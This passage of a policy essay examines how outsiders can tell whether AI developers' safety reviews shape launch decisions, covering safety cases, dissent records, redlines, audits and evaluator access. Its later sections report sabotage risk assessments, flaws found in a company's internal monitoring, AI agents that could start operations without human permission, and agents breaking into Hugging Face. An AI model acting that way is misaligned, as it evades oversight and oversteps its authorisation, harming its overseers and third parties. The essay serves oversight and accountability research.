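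A safety case gives outsiders more to check. *Safety cases for frontier AI* (Buhl, Sett and colleagues, 2024) defines it as a structured argument, supported by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a particular use. Aviation and nuclear power already use them. Typically, the developer writes the case before a major decision, and someone else reviews it before it goes to the decision-makers. The decision-makers should assume the system is unsafe unless the argument convinces them otherwise.

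In one illustration, Buhl and colleagues define unacceptable risk as a chance of at least one in ten million per year that the system causes an event killing 1,000 or more people. The developer argues that its model is not capable enough to cause such an event, and supports each step with test results or expert advice. If people find ways to make the model more capable than the developer allowed for, the developer must write a new safety case.

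An outsider can read a safety case and ask which test result would have defeated its argument. If no plausible result would have, the safety case could not have changed the decision. But a developer can also decide to launch first and then write the argument to justify that decision. Critics say safety cases create false confidence because they are so hard to write and review well. Buhl and colleagues found little evidence about whether safety cases work in other industries, although most people who use them think they do.

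### What the developer writes down

People who take a difficult decision seriously will sometimes disagree. If a company's records show that reviewers objected, and that leaders either changed the plan or explained why they hadn't, the review at least reached the people in charge. Anthropic's policy requires the company to investigate and document staff reports of possible breaches, and to update the board on them every quarter. The company can choose whether to tell the public about serious confirmed breaches.

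It would help if companies published figures on the whistleblowing reports they receive. AIWI, which works on whistleblowing at AI companies, recommends tracking how many reports a company receives, how many are anonymous and how often whistleblowers suffer retaliation. A high share of anonymous reports may mean that employees don't trust the system.

When a developer admits a specific failure, the admission is good evidence that its reviews do more than protect it only if the admission is damaging. Anthropic disclosed in 2024 that it had run some tests late and that some had left out basic techniques for drawing out a model's full abilities. It judged that all the lapses posed minimal risk, so a company that only wanted to look candid could have made the same admission. Anthropic's later disclosure about its missing bioweapon filters was more damaging and is therefore better evidence.

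A developer's response to outside criticism shows more than its decision to invite it. METR (2026) reviewed Anthropic's report on the risk of sabotage by Opus 4.6 and then a revised version dated three weeks later, so readers can trace what changed. METR also wrote two versions of its review of the February risk report, because it expected Anthropic to correct its summary of the survey. The correction would resolve one significant criticism and one minor one, but it would not change METR's view that the evidence failed to support the conclusion. Rewording a summary is also much easier than running a new test or delaying a model.

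Anthropic had the right to veto METR's review but let it appear without redactions. This is some evidence that the company accepts criticism. But METR was free to tell people the review was under way, so a veto might have attracted attention.

A redline, a copy of a document with every edit marked, helps outsiders notice when a developer weakens a promise. Zhu checked the redline for version 3.1 of Anthropic's policy and found that it showed all five material changes, two of which the company's notes did not fully describe. By contrast, Anthropic's statutory framework has a changelog covering four versions, but readers cannot check it because the company has withdrawn the three earlier texts. Redlines are still weak evidence that reviews improve decisions, because a company can openly weaken a rule it never intended to follow.

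The table ranks the markers from strongest to weakest when present. The order is a judgement, because nobody has measured these ratios for real developers.

| Marker | How to measure it | How to fake it | Innocent explanation if it is missing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Costly restraint under a published threshold | Length of the delay, lost customers and competitors' launches in the meantime | Announce an unrealistic launch date, then blame safety for missing it | No model crossed the threshold |
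| Reviews that sometimes say no | Share of reviews with a bad result, and what followed | Reject a version that nobody planned to release | The models were safe |
| A reviewer who can stop a release | Who has the final say, and how often they have refused | Appoint someone who always agrees | Leaders follow the reviewer's advice anyway |
| Recorded dissent and overrides | Number of serious objections, and leaders' written replies | Record only trivial objections | Staff agreed, or settled the matter in conversation |
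| Action after outside criticism | Tests, safeguards and launch plans before and after | Change only the wording of the report | The critic was wrong |
| Threshold and response fixed in advance | A dated document that names both a result and an action | Set the threshold far above the next model's abilities | Nobody yet knows how to measure the danger |
| Specific, unfavourable findings | Number of findings that a critic or opposing lawyer could use | Admit only small faults | The details would help attackers |
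| Review finished before the decision | Its date compared with the first launch commitment | Settle the launch privately, then finish the review on time | An urgent security fix could not wait |
| Redlined revisions | Comparison of the marked copy with both versions | Hide an important change among hundreds of small ones | A complete rewrite would make the redline unreadable |

### Two hard cases

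Suppose a developer has released ten models without delaying any of them. If none came close to a threshold, nearly every developer would have released all ten, whatever its reviews were for, so outsiders can learn almost nothing from the record. But if three of the models had crossed a threshold that required a delay, the same record would be strong evidence that the reviews mainly protect the developer.

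Outsiders need to know how often the rules could have applied, as well as how often the company stopped. They could also check whether the tests were too easy to pass by running them on a newer model that everyone agrees is much more capable. If that model also gets a reassuring result, the tests may never have been able to reveal a problem.

The other hard case is a delay that makes the company more valuable. Anthropic's shares rose about 7% after it announced its training delay in November 2026. A company that only wanted a good record might also have delayed if it had expected that rise. In an invented example, if 70% of developers whose reviews drive decisions would accept a profitable delay, and 50% of those whose reviews only build a record would too, the delay is 1.4 times as likely from the first group, instead of 4 times. Someone who began with even odds would then be 58% confident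 that the reviews drive decisions, instead of 80%.

The relevant cost is the one the executives expected when they made the decision, and they could not have known how investors would react. Outsiders could look for losses that a higher share price doesn't make up for, such as a competitor taking the lead. They would learn even more from whether Anthropic delays a model when investors are likely to object.

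### What would access to the company add?

A developer could show most of these markers and still have decided on a particular launch before the review began. Public documents usually leave out early drafts, arguments in meetings and tests the company decided not to run. Samadi therefore gives separate scores for how clearly a document supports its claims and how much confidence the evidence deserves.

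Outside compliance reviewers could see more. Homewood and colleagues distinguish a compliance review, which checks whether a company follows its framework, from an adequacy review, which checks whether the framework is good enough. They list four kinds of evidence a compliance reviewer could use:

- **Structural:** organisation charts and board minutes, which show who was supposed to decide.
- **Procedural:** internal reports and approval emails, which can show when people decided and what they had read.
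- **Operational:** interviews, message threads and meetings, which can reveal whether managers had already fixed the launch date.
- **Technical:** test results, system logs and the models themselves, which show whether the evidence was sound.

A compliance review has its own weaknesses. Employees may hold back information or move sensitive conversations to places that leave no record. The reviewer may be lenient to keep a large client. If the framework is vague, the review can become box-ticking. An outsider may also be able to infer the company's aims from its choice of reviewer. A law firm has little expertise in frontier AI, but lawyer-client confidentiality may protect its findings from disclosure.

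Audits could go further. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) describes four levels of audit, with rough and very uncertain estimates of their cost.

| Level | Length and estimated cost | What auditors could detect | What they could still miss |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Weeks to a few months, $300,000 to $600,000 | Dangerous abilities that standard tests reveal, and obvious gaps between policies and documents | Gaps between documents and actual practice |
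| 2 | Months, $1 million or more | Careless work, cherry-picked results and broken procedures in the areas they sample | Problems elsewhere, and sophisticated fraud |
| 3 | Several years, several million dollars a year | Most concealment, including major secret training runs | Very sophisticated deception |
| 4 | Continuous, several million dollars a year | Deliberate deception, including fairly small secret training runs | Entirely new ways of evading detection |

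Level 2 is the first at which an outsider could learn much about the decision function. Auditors would read release checklists and decision records, and ask staff how the company makes decisions in practice. They could confirm that it followed its release procedure for a particular model. To learn whether a bad result would have stopped the launch, they would need to examine cases with bad or nearly bad results and compare the launch plans from before and after those results came in. In January 2026, Brundage and colleagues considered level 1 achievable, expected level 2 to become possible by the middle of the year, and thought level 4 was not yet feasible.

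Evaluators who work inside a company can test its safeguards directly. METR reports that one of its staff spent three weeks attacking some of Anthropic's internal monitoring and security systems and found several new vulnerabilities. An evaluator who stayed through a launch could also watch how managers reacted to such findings.

Access can also make evaluators more cautious about what they publish. For METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026), Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI shared their most capable internal models and other private information. METR concluded that AI agents inside the companies could plausibly have started small operations without human permission, but could not have made them very hard to shut down. The companies could not veto the report, but they could redact their own information or silently withdraw from the project before approving any of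 that information for publication. METR admitted that it sometimes left out unflattering claims that were neither solidly defensible nor very relevant to its main assessment, and that its need for good relationships with the companies had affected its judgement.

After OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, METR called for independent investigations of serious incidents. The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root-cause investigations* reports that METR wants investigators to be able to run the models involved, read full transcripts, interview staff and search the training data. Most of this access would help explain why a model misbehaved. The interviews could also show whether anyone gave a warning and who decided to carry on.

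Whistleblowers can reveal the facts a company would most like to hide, such as a launch date that managers set before testing began. But one employee may know only part of what happened, and employees who saw a review work well have little reason to contact a journalist.

A lawsuit can force a company to hand over emails and drafts it never meant to publish, and lawyers can question its executives under oath. This evidence could show whether OpenAI rushed its testing of GPT-4o, as Adam Raine's parents allege. However, a case can settle before the public sees the evidence. Lawsuits also usually follow harm, so they are much more likely to expose a warning that a company ignored than one that led it to cancel a launch.
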